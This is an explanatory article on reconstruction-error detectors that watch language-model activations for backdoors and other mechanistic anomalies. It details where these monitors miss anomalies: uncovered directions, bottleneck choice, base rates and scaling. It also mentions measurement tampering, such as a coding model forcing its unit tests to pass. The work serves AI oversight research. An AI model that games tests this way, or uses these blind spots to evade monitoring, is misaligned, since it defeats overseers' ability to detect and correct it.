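# Reconstruction-error anomaly detectors on neural network activations

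## What is a reconstruction-error detector, and what is it asked to find?

A reconstruction-error detector monitors the internal state of a neural network. It is trained to compress and rebuild that state on inputs known to be normal, and it flags any later input that produces a state it rebuilds badly. AI safety researchers study these detectors as a way to notice when a model produces an ordinary-looking answer through unusual internal processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, calls the general approach mechanistic monitoring, in contrast to behavioural monitoring, which looks only at a model's outputs.

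### From activation to flag

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes one list of numbers per token through the layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called the activation, or hidden state. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, it contains a few thousand numbers. Few of them can be interpreted on their own, but together they carry the information that later layers use.

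Building a detector begins with trusted data, meaning inputs on which the operator assumes the model behaves normally. The operator runs the model on these inputs and stores the activations from a chosen layer and token. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on the activations of every layer to tell whether a statement was true. Classifiers on the middle layers carried over best to new situations, while those on the early layers found little signal. Because these classifiers were trained to detect truth, the result is only a hint about which layers an anomaly detector should use.

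The second step is to fit a model that rebuilds the stored activations under some restriction, such as a narrow middle layer or a limit on how many units can be active at once. Without a restriction, the detector could copy every activation perfectly and would learn nothing about which ones are normal. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and on trusted data the second was always twice the first. A detector with room for one number could keep the first and double it to get the second. It would rebuild (3, 6) exactly, but it would also return (3, 6) when given (3, 1).

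The third step is to score the activation by its reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. For (3, 1) in the example, this is 0² + 5² = 25. Principal component analysis, autoencoders and their variants compress activations differently, so they give the same activation different scores.

The operator then needs a threshold above which a score raises a flag. One common method is to hold back part of the trusted data, score it, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1 normal input in 100 will then raise a flag, as long as later normal inputs resemble the trusted ones, which they often do not. Mallen and colleagues, for example, fitted their anomaly detector on easy questions but wanted it to pass truthful answers to hard questions as normal too, and they note that this could make the threshold difficult to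 choose. Text adds another complication because a prompt has many tokens. If a detector scored each token separately with a 1% false-flag rate, and the errors were independent, a normal 100-token prompt would raise at least one flag 63% of the time. The operator therefore has to score only one token, such as the last, or combine the token scores and set the threshold for whole prompts.

### The task of mechanistic anomaly detection

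In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano described what such a detector should find. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model represents internally when nobody can rely on its output. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. On every training example, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model again correctly predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. The output looks the same as in ordinary cases, so he asks whether the model made its prediction for the normal reason or a different one.

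Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in a post on empirical research in the field, defined the idea as a task. A function, usually a neural network, receives inputs from a trusted distribution, on which its behaviour counts as normal by assumption, and from an untrusted distribution, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous inputs. Whoever builds the detector has the network, a sample of trusted inputs and perhaps some untrusted inputs, but never labels that mark the anomalies. With such labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification. The task excludes them because the worst behaviour may be of a kind that nobody has yet seen. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, describes the hope as catching bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

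*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes an online setting, where the detector learns only from trusted data, from an offline setting, where it can also learn from untrusted, unlabelled test data. The online setting is harder and corresponds to cases where a failure must be caught the first time it happens. A plain reconstruction detector fits the online setting because it needs only trusted activations.

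Researchers have not agreed on what a mechanism is, so the task lacks a settled definition. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that finding a definition may be the biggest part of the problem. ARC has looked for a formal account of what it means to explain a model's output. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a measurable proxy, treating two inputs as sharing a mechanism to the extent that small changes to the model's parameters make its error on both rise and fall together. In most experiments, a mechanistic anomaly has a looser meaning, which is that the model reaches its output by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted data.

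A reconstruction-error detector takes in an activation vector and measures how well it can rebuild it. This measurement does not involve mechanisms, in either the loose or the strict sense. To infer anything about mechanisms from the error, one has to assume that an unusual process detectably changes the activations. Keenan and colleagues point out that every method of this family relies on that assumption.

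### Three kinds of test case

To test a detector, experimenters need to know which inputs are anomalous, even though the detector is not given this information. So most of the evidence comes from models that researchers have deliberately altered or from data they have constructed.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code phrase or a small pattern of pixels. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

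Measurement tampering means making measurements look good without achieving the outcome they stand for. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model that forces its unit tests (small programs that check its work) to pass instead of completing the task.

A quirky model is a language model that researchers fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. In the addition task of Mallen and colleagues, the model judges sums correctly when the prompt contains "Alice", but when the prompt contains "Bob", it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

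Christiano liked backdoors as a test because they put two clearly different processes into one model and because anyone can check whether a detector has found them. He separates this task from a harder one, in which the investigator receives a model and must work out whether it has a backdoor without seeing the trigger. A detector that runs while the model is in use receives the suspicious input and only needs to recognise it as an attack. It is uncertain how far success on backdoors would carry over to a model that nobody had tampered with. Jenner and colleagues concede that all benchmarks with a known ground truth may be poor proxies for realistic cases.

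In two of these families, the trusted data are also easier than the rest. Roger and colleagues restrict their trusted set to simple cases in which every measurement agrees with the truth, reasoning that people can only vouch for what they understand. Mallen and colleagues fit their detector on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and test it on the hardest quarter, treating Alice's answers as normal and Bob's as anomalous. Alice's hard questions are therefore new to the detector in their difficulty, although the model handles them in the approved way.

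### Unfamiliar mechanism and unfamiliar content

Suppose an accountant who has only ever seen invoices in English receives one in Portuguese. She looks up a few words, checks the amounts against the order, and approves it. The next invoice is in English, for a routine sum from a regular supplier, and she approves it without checking because the supplier has bribed her. A monitor that reacts to unusual paperwork will stop the Portuguese invoice and let the English one through.

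The Portuguese invoice is an example of unfamiliar content, meaning subject matter, wording or format that is absent from the trusted data but that the model may still process normally. The bribe is an example of an unfamiliar mechanism behind familiar content. The two can also occur together. For example, a backdoor trigger may itself be a strange string of characters, and a detector may then correctly flag the input only because the string is strange. ARC makes the same distinction. It aims to detect inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, and it allows that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on an outlier.

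Older work on anomaly detection mostly sorts anomalies by their content. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) divide them into semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class missing from the normal data, and covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as when a sketch replaces a photograph. Both can be identified from the data without examining the network. Reconstruction error depends on activations, which reflect both the input text and how the network processed it. It therefore falls between this older task and the newer one of detecting unfamiliar mechanisms, and whether a high score is evidence of such a mechanism is in dispute.

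An unfamiliar mechanism can also be harmless. Christiano imagines a model trained only on days when nobody tries to rob the vault. Later, the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because a defence stops a robber. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so a detector working exactly as intended might flag the defence as readily as a tampered camera.

### Rival detectors and measures of success

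Researchers usually compare reconstruction detectors with methods that only measure how far a new activation lies from the trusted ones, without reconstructing it. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the trusted mean with each direction scaled by how much the trusted data vary along it. A deviation of 3 units therefore counts for much more in a direction where trusted activations typically vary by 1 unit than in one where they vary by 10.

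The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted activations lie around a new activation with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours. A point just outside a tight cluster can therefore score high even when it is close to the overall mean. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed the method in *LOF* (2000) to give each object a degree of being an outlier instead of a yes-or-no label. Johnston and colleagues applied both the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance to language models. They had to store all the trusted activations for the local outlier factor, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix for each layer.

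The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is attractive because experimenters can compute it without choosing a threshold. But anyone who deploys a detector must choose one, and Mallen and colleagues observe that the choice depends on how bad false positives are relative to false negatives.

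Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of anomalies that it flags. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of normal inputs, and reports the recall at that threshold. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positive class, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but reverses the meaning of "false positive".

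Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this measure. For example, one detector might score 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the remaining 10% no differently from normal inputs. Another might score every anomaly above 95% of normal inputs and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first has a recall of about 90% and the second has a recall of zero.

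Even the better of these would give an operator a great deal of work if anomalies were rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly and that the detector has 90% recall with 1% false positives. Out of a million inputs, 100 are anomalies:

| | Inputs | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 100 | 90 |
| Normal inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112. Raising recall to 100% would improve this only to 1 in 101. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) likewise concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

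The problem is easy to miss in benchmarks because their anomalies are usually common. In the code-based benchmark of Roger and colleagues, tampered cases make up 40% of the validation data, and at that proportion 98% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at 1 anomaly in 10,000, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. A rate that low is also hard to measure, since it would produce on average one false flag in about 11,000 normal inputs, and Mallen and colleagues used 1,000 test examples per dataset in their main experiments.

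## How do PCA, autoencoders and variational autoencoders score an activation?

Principal component analysis (PCA), autoencoders and variational autoencoders each give an activation a single score. They differ in which deviations from the trusted data raise the score and by how much. PCA's score is the simplest, and the other two are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### The PCA residual

PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. To fit a detector, the operator subtracts the mean μ of the trusted activations from each of them and computes the covariance matrix, which records how much every pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions u₁, …, uₙ, where n is the number of coordinates in an activation, and the matching eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ are the variances of the trusted activations along them. The operator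 keeps only the first k directions.

To score a new activation x, the detector first centres it by subtracting μ. It then measures how far the centred activation extends along each direction, which gives the coordinates yᵢ = uᵢ · (x − μ). From the first k coordinates alone, it rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = μ + y₁u₁ + … + yₖuₖ

The PCA residual is the part left over, x − x̂. Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives its squared length:

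‖x − x̂‖² = yₖ₊₁² + yₖ₊₂² + … + yₙ²

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes this score for image classifiers, using the activations just before the last layer. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022) calls the unsquared length the feature reconstruction error and reports that an ordinary processor can fit and run the detector efficiently. Some papers divide the squared length by n to get a mean squared error. Taking the square root or dividing by n doesn't change how a detector ranks activations.

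*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the two definitions of PCA, retaining the most variance and minimizing reconstruction error, are equivalent. The average squared error on the trusted activations is λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ, the total variance along the dropped directions. A residual therefore means little unless compared with the residuals of normal activations at the same k.

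### Mahalanobis distance in the same coordinates

The Mahalanobis distance uses the same mean, directions and variances. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square as a sum over the PCA coordinates:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₙ²/λₙ

Unlike this formula, the PCA residual has no terms for the top k directions, so an activation can lie any distance from the mean along them without adding to its score. The residual also leaves the remaining terms unscaled, so a deviation of 0.5 in one direction adds 0.25 whether trusted activations typically vary by 2 units in that direction or by 0.01.

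For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, already centred and aligned with the PCA directions, and the trusted data has variances of 100, 4 and 0.01 along them, so the standard deviations are 10, 2 and 0.1. Point A is (0, 6, 0), which is 3 standard deviations from the mean along the second direction. Point B is (0, 0, 0.5), which is 5 standard deviations from the mean along the third. Point C is (50, 0, 0), which is also 5 standard deviations from the mean, but along the first. The last row of the table gives the score that 1% of trusted activations would exceed if they followed a normal distribution.

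| | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared PCA residual, k = 1 | Squared PCA residual, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 6, 0) | 9 | 36 | 0 |
| B = (0, 0, 0.5) | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C = (50, 0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold for 1% false flags | 11.3 | 26.5 | 0.066 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks B above A. With k = 1, the PCA residual ranks A above B, because A's 6 units count in full while B's half unit is tiny next to the usual variation along the second direction. At the 1% thresholds, the Mahalanobis detector flags B but not A, and the PCA detector flags A but not B. With k = 2, the detector also rebuilds the second direction, so A's score drops to zero. B's residual stays the same but is now far above the lower threshold. C passes the PCA detector at both settings because its whole deviation lies along a direction that the detector rebuilds exactly.

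Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which directions of deviation are useful for detecting anomalies. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and took photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The classifier's final activations had 512 coordinates, and the top 9 directions held about 70% of the variance. The Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean reached an AUROC of 0.939. Summing only the terms for directions 10 to 512 gave 0.941, while using only the top 9 gave 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of plain Euclidean distance from the mean.

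This supports dropping the top directions, as the PCA residual does, but not leaving the others unscaled, since the sum over directions 10 to 512 still divided each squared coordinate by its variance. The house numbers were also unfamiliar content, so the experiment cannot show which directions would reveal an unfamiliar mechanism. The directions that were best for detection contributed little to the classifier's task. A simple classifier using only directions 10 to 512 was correct 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one using only the top 9. A large deviation in such directions may have almost no effect on what the network does.

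### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder e turns an activation into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder d turns the code back into a full-length activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average reconstruction error on N trusted activations:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖²

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the score of a new activation x is its squared reconstruction error, ‖x − d(e(x))‖². Training lowers this error on trusted activations. The loss contains no term for anomalies, so the operator can only assume that the error stays high on other activations. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) disputes this assumption.

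If the encoder and decoder are both linear (each only multiplies its input by a matrix), the best possible autoencoder has exactly the PCA residual as its error. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved this for centred data. The code has only k numbers, so all the reconstructions lie in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. The point in a subspace closest to an activation is the activation's perpendicular projection, so the best encoder and decoder for that subspace compute this projection. The average error is smallest when the subspace contains the k directions with the largest variances. In the three-variance example with k = 1, keeping the first direction leaves an average error of 4.01, while keeping the second would leave 100.01.

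Baldi and Hornik also showed that the loss has no other minimum where training could get stuck. At every other point where the gradient is zero, some small change to the weights lowers the error. The weights are not unique, because multiplying the code by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the decoder applies the inverse. The hidden units therefore need not align with individual PCA directions, but this does not affect the score, which depends only on the combined map from input to output.

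Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) showed in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that penalizing the squared weights makes a linear autoencoder learn the individual PCA directions while shrinking the variances along them. Its reconstructions are then somewhat smaller than the originals even within the top k directions, so a very large deviation there leaves some error.

Training a linear autoencoder does not always reach the PCA solution. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) analyses autoencoders in which the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. If the code is narrow and the initial weights are large, training can get stuck in directions along which the data do not vary. Baldi and Hornik's proof assumes that no such directions exist, but they exist whenever there are fewer trusted samples than coordinates. An operator who wants the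 linear score can avoid the problem by computing the eigenvectors directly with a standard algorithm, which Baldi and Hornik considered better than gradient training.

The reason to train an autoencoder is therefore that a nonlinear decoder can produce reconstructions that lie on a curved surface, which helps when trusted activations follow a curve. Suppose trusted activations have two coordinates, the first spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the second always equal to the square of the first. The point (2, 4) is normal, but (0, 4) is anomalous even though each of its coordinates is within the normal range.

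The two coordinates have zero correlation because the second is equally large for positive and negative values of the first, so their covariance matrix does not reflect the rule that connects them. The second coordinate has slightly more variance (1.42 against 1.33), so PCA with k = 1 keeps it and scores each point by the square of its first coordinate. This gives the normal point (2, 4) a score of 4 and the anomaly (0, 4) a score of 0. The squared Mahalanobis distance also ranks them in the wrong order, with 8 for the normal point and 5 for the anomaly. An autoencoder with a one-number code that had learned the curve would reconstruct (2, 4) perfectly. Its error on (0, 4) would be at least 3.75, the squared distance from that point to the nearest part of the curve.

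Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues analysed a high-dimensional version of this situation in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026). Their data contain two hidden factors that depend on each other but have zero correlation. PCA and linear autoencoders recover only the factor that adds variance, whereas a nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit can recover both if its nonlinearity suits the dependence. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can recover the second factor when it depends on the square of the first, as in the parabola, but not when the dependence appears only at the third power. Tanh, an S-shaped function, can recover it in the third-power case but not in the squared one.

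In the same model, the nonlinear autoencoder had a higher reconstruction error on held-out data than the linear one, even though it had found more of the structure. It decoded with the same weight vector it used for encoding, so all its reconstructions still lay on a straight line, and no line gives a lower average squared error than the one PCA finds. A larger decoder would not have this limitation. Conde Mendes and colleagues show that choosing the detector with the lower error on held-out trusted data, the obvious criterion when there are no labelled anomalies, can select the model that has learned less about what makes the data normal.

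### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution over codes instead of a single code. For an activation x, the encoder gives a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ for each unit j of the code, which together define a normal distribution q(z|x). The network draws a code z by adding random noise with standard deviation sⱼ to each mⱼ, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from z. The model also includes a prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes that is usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in every unit.

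Together, the prior and the decoder define a probability density p(x) for every possible activation. A low density would be a natural sign of an anomaly, but computing it exactly would mean adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is usually infeasible. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log of the density, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

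The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. It is the average, over codes drawn from q(z|x), of the log density that the decoder gives to the actual activation. If the decoder describes each activation as its reconstruction d(z) plus normally distributed noise with variance c in every coordinate, then

−log p(x|z) = ‖x − d(z)‖²/(2c) + (n/2) log(2πc)

So if c is fixed, this part of the score is the ordinary squared error divided by 2c, plus a constant.

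The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this activation lies from the prior. For normal distributions it has an exact formula:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²)

A variational autoencoder's KL divergence term is zero when the encoder's distribution matches the prior, with every mean at 0 and every standard deviation at 1, and it grows as the means move away from 0. For a single latent unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, the term is 0.32 when the mean is 0 and 4.82 when the mean is 3.

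The anomaly score is the ELBO with its sign reversed:

score = E[‖x − d(z)‖²]/(2c) + KL + constant

Unlike a plain autoencoder, the VAE also penalizes unusual codes. This partly addresses the reason the detector missed point C in the three-variance example. C lay far out along a direction that the detector kept, so the detector could rebuild it perfectly. If a VAE encoded such a point with a mean far from zero, it would add half the square of that mean to the point's score, much as the Mahalanobis distance adds a term for every direction.

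The variance c determines how heavily the squared error counts relative to the KL term. A squared error of 2 adds 1 to the score when c = 1, but it adds 100 when c = 0.01, enough to outweigh most KL terms. The ELBO can also be a loose bound on the log density. According to Kingma and Welling, the gap between the two is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the activation. A high score may therefore mean that the activation is improbable under the model, or only that the encoder approximates the true distribution of codes badly.

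Not all papers that report results for a "VAE" use this score. *Anomaly Detection for imbalanced datasets with Deep Generative Models* (2018) uses the full bound, averaged over 100 random codes to make it stable. *Anomaly Detection for Skin Disease Images Using Variational Autoencoder* (2018) also defines the KL term alone as a score. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) passes the mean code to the decoder without sampling, and its proposed score keeps only the scaled squared error. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025), which monitors language models for backdoors, describes the reconstruction loss as the score for both its autoencoder and its VAE. When the score omits the KL term, the penalty on unusual codes still shapes training but adds nothing to the score of a new activation.

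Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, compared the reconstruction term, the KL term and the full bound on images. In one test they trained on nine classes of clothing and treated the tenth as anomalous. In another they trained on brain scans of healthy people and looked for slices with tumours. In most settings the reconstruction term separated the anomalies less well than either of the other two. It did better mainly when the model was severely constrained, for example by a very small code. The ranking also depended on tuning. For the class of clothing with the largest gap between the reconstruction and KL terms, a single change to c brought the KL term to an AUROC of 0.82, well above the reconstruction term. The finding may not carry over from pixels to activations, but it is a reason to report the reconstruction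 and KL terms separately.

### Choices that change the score

The formulas leave several decisions to the operator, and each of them can change which activations a detector flags.

One choice is which layer to take the activation from. Researchers working on image classifiers often use the final features, just before the output. Ndiour and colleagues applied linear methods such as PCA there but used nonlinear kernel methods for intermediate layers. Chaudhary and Barez fitted PCA, an autoencoder, a VAE and the Mahalanobis distance to layer 9 activations from two Meta language models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They chose this layer because they had found it particularly informative for detecting backdoors. An operator who has no examples of the anomaly cannot choose a layer that way, so results from a layer picked with knowledge of the attack may overstate how well the detector would work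 in practice.

In a language model, the operator must also choose which token's activation to score. Chaudhary and Barez used the last token's. In this type of model, each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire prompt. But it reflects an earlier trigger only as far as the model has carried that information forward. When the same researchers replaced single tokens with the mean of the others, the output changed most for replacements at the trigger's position, and the effect dropped quickly over the following tokens. This experiment measured influence on the output, not detectability, but it suggests that the signal could be stronger at the trigger, whose position an operator would not know.

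The bottleneck size is k for PCA and the number of code units for an autoencoder. A bottleneck that is too small leaves ordinary variation in the error, which hides subtle anomalies, while one that is too large lets the detector reconstruct the anomalies too. For PCA, adding a direction never raises a score, and at k = n every activation scores zero. A common rule keeps enough directions to account for a set share of the variance of the trusted activations. In the three-variance example, the first direction accounts for 96% and the first two for 99.99%. A 95% rule would give k = 1 and flag A but not B, while a 99% rule would give k = 2 and flag B but not A.

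Zimmerer and colleagues argue that the size of the code largely determines whether a VAE can rebuild anomalies, and that researchers often hide this dependence by tuning the model on labelled examples, an unwanted form of supervision. The same objection applies to an activation detector if its designers choose the code size that best catches a known backdoor.

Scaling matters because a few coordinates in a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. If one coordinate has a typical size of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a typical size of 1, a 10% error on the large coordinate adds 10,000 to the squared error, while rebuilding all the others as zero adds only about 4,095. Training an autoencoder on such data strongly favors reconstructing the large coordinate accurately and does little to make it learn the rest. In PCA, a large coordinate that also varies a lot takes up one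 of the top k directions, so deviations along it don't add to the score.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the trusted data avoids this, but changes what the detector measures. In the three-variance example, A becomes (0, 3, 0) and B becomes (0, 0, 5). Their squared lengths are then 9 and 25, the same as their squared Mahalanobis distances, and PCA cannot choose a top direction because all three variances equal 1. Real coordinates are correlated, so some directions would still have more variance than others after rescaling, but these would differ from the original ones. The full Mahalanobis distance does not change under any such rescaling.

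An operator can combine scores from many layers instead of relying on one. Activations at different layers can differ greatly in size, so the layer with the largest errors would dominate an average of raw errors. The usual remedy is to measure each layer's score in standard deviations from its trusted mean. Averaging still dilutes an anomaly that appears at only one layer. In a model with 32 layers, a score 6 standard deviations too high at one layer raises the average by 0.19. If the layers' scores varied independently, that would be about 1 standard deviation of the average, too little to stand out. Taking the maximum over layers would preserve the signal but, like scoring every token separately, would raise more false flags.

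A detector can also learn a weight for each layer. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with house numbers, a weighted combination of all layers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.939 to 0.984. However, the weights come from logistic regression, which needs examples of anomalies. With a classifier for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, their tuned version of the distance reached 0.974 on TinyImageNet images when it was tuned on images of that kind, but only 0.719 when it was not.

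The number of trusted samples has to be large relative to the number of coordinates. Chaudhary and Barez had a dataset of 2,840 samples for Llama-2 7B and 40,000 training samples for Llama-3 8B, and both models' activations have 4,096 coordinates. After centring, 2,840 points can span at most 2,839 directions. In the remaining 1,257 or more, the estimated variance is exactly zero, so the Mahalanobis formula divides by zero. The operator can leave those directions out or add a small constant to every variance, but the size of the constant then determines how much deviations in those directions raise the score.

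The PCA residual remains finite in this case, but its scores on the fitting data are misleadingly low. The activations used for fitting have no component in the 1,257 directions, whereas a new normal activation generally has one and so scores higher. A threshold based on the fitting data would flag too many normal inputs, so the operator has to set it on held-out data.

The Mahalanobis distance needs substantially more samples than coordinates. With only slightly more, the smallest variances are underestimated, and the formula divides by them. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 coordinates, a detector fitted on 5,000 samples gives new normal activations an average squared distance about 5.5 times that of the samples it was fitted on. With 40,000 samples, the excess is about 11%. Held-out data can correct the threshold for this inflation, but they cannot remove the extra noise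 caused by giving the most weight to the directions with the least accurate variance estimates.

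## What does the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation using only a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs mainly to interpret neural networks, because many of the units in the middle layer, called latents, respond to something a person can recognise, such as spiders on a web. An operator can also use an SAE's squared reconstruction error as an anomaly score, as with an ordinary autoencoder. But an SAE restricts its middle layer differently, so a high error can have different causes.

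### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) describe in *At the Edge of Understanding*, the encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds a vector b and replaces negative values with zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder multiplies the resulting list of latents by a second matrix:

x̂ = Dz

Each column of D is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of the active latents' directions, each weighted by how strongly its latent is active. The whole set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the average over many activations of

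loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Every active latent adds to the penalty, so training leaves most latents at zero. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and an average of 66 were active on each input.

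The right value of λ depends on the size of the activations, because doubling every activation multiplies the error by four but the penalty only by two. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for four of their six models, but needed 300 or 700 for OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B, whose activations were about 34 times as large.

A top-k SAE limits the active latents directly. It keeps the k largest outputs of the encoder and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty:

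z = TopK(Wx + b)

loss = ‖x − Dz‖²

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) used this variant on image classifiers, with k between 64 and 384. An unusual image cannot activate more than k latents, however complex it is. The paper lists the fixed k as a limitation, because some normal images may need many concepts and others very few.

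### A wide middle layer with few active latents

An ordinary autoencoder restricts its code by making it short, whereas an SAE's code is usually longer than the activation and is restricted by a limit on how many latents are active. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 coordinates into 65,536 latents, or 16 per coordinate. Without the limit on active latents, an SAE with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, could rebuild every activation exactly, including anomalies.

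Suppose trusted activations have two coordinates, and each lies on one of three rays from the origin, pointing right, up or left. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can reconstruct only the points on a single line, so it would have large errors on many trusted activations. With a two-number code, it would reconstruct every point in the plane, so it would detect no anomalies. A top-k SAE with one latent per ray and k = 1 reconstructs all the trusted activations exactly. Given the anomalous point (3, 3), it returns either (3, 0) or (0, 3), with a squared error of 9.

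If an SAE instead uses an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2, the best code for (3, 3) activates the "right" and "up" latents at 2.9 each. The error is only 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the normal point (3, 0), but two latents are active instead of one. An unusual combination of familiar directions can therefore raise the error of a top-k SAE while mainly raising the number of active latents in an L1 SAE.

The training data often differ too. A standard reconstruction detector learns only from trusted activations, while researchers often train SAEs on broad text so that the dictionary covers many concepts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the Llama SAE on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. A low error from that SAE means that an activation resembles activations from these unvetted chats. If the chats include the behaviour that an operator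 wants to catch, the dictionary may contain directions for it, and the SAE may reconstruct the corresponding activations well.

An operator can avoid this by training the SAE on trusted data. Chen and colleagues did so with about 206,000 activations per model, or only about 13 for each of the 16,384 latents. A dictionary trained on so little data probably lacks directions for many harmless features, so later inputs that contain them may score as anomalies.

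### What the error contains

Part of the error comes from features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose a model represents something new along a direction unrelated to any in the dictionary. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the new one, so the best single latent could account for only about half a percent of the new component's squared length. Almost all of the component would stay in the error unless very many latents became active.

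A new feature may also lie close to a combination of existing directions, as (3, 3) did in the three-ray example. An L1 SAE can then represent it with a few extra latents and little error. So the error depends both on whether the dictionary lacks the feature and on how the feature relates to the directions already there.

Another part of the error is shrinkage, which the L1 penalty causes even when the dictionary is complete. Take an activation that lies exactly along one latent's direction with strength a. The SAE can choose the latent's strength z, and its loss is

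(a − z)² + λz

If a is larger than λ/2, the loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The latent is then too weak by λ/2, which adds λ²/4 to the error whatever the value of a. If a is smaller than λ/2, the latent stays off and the error is a².

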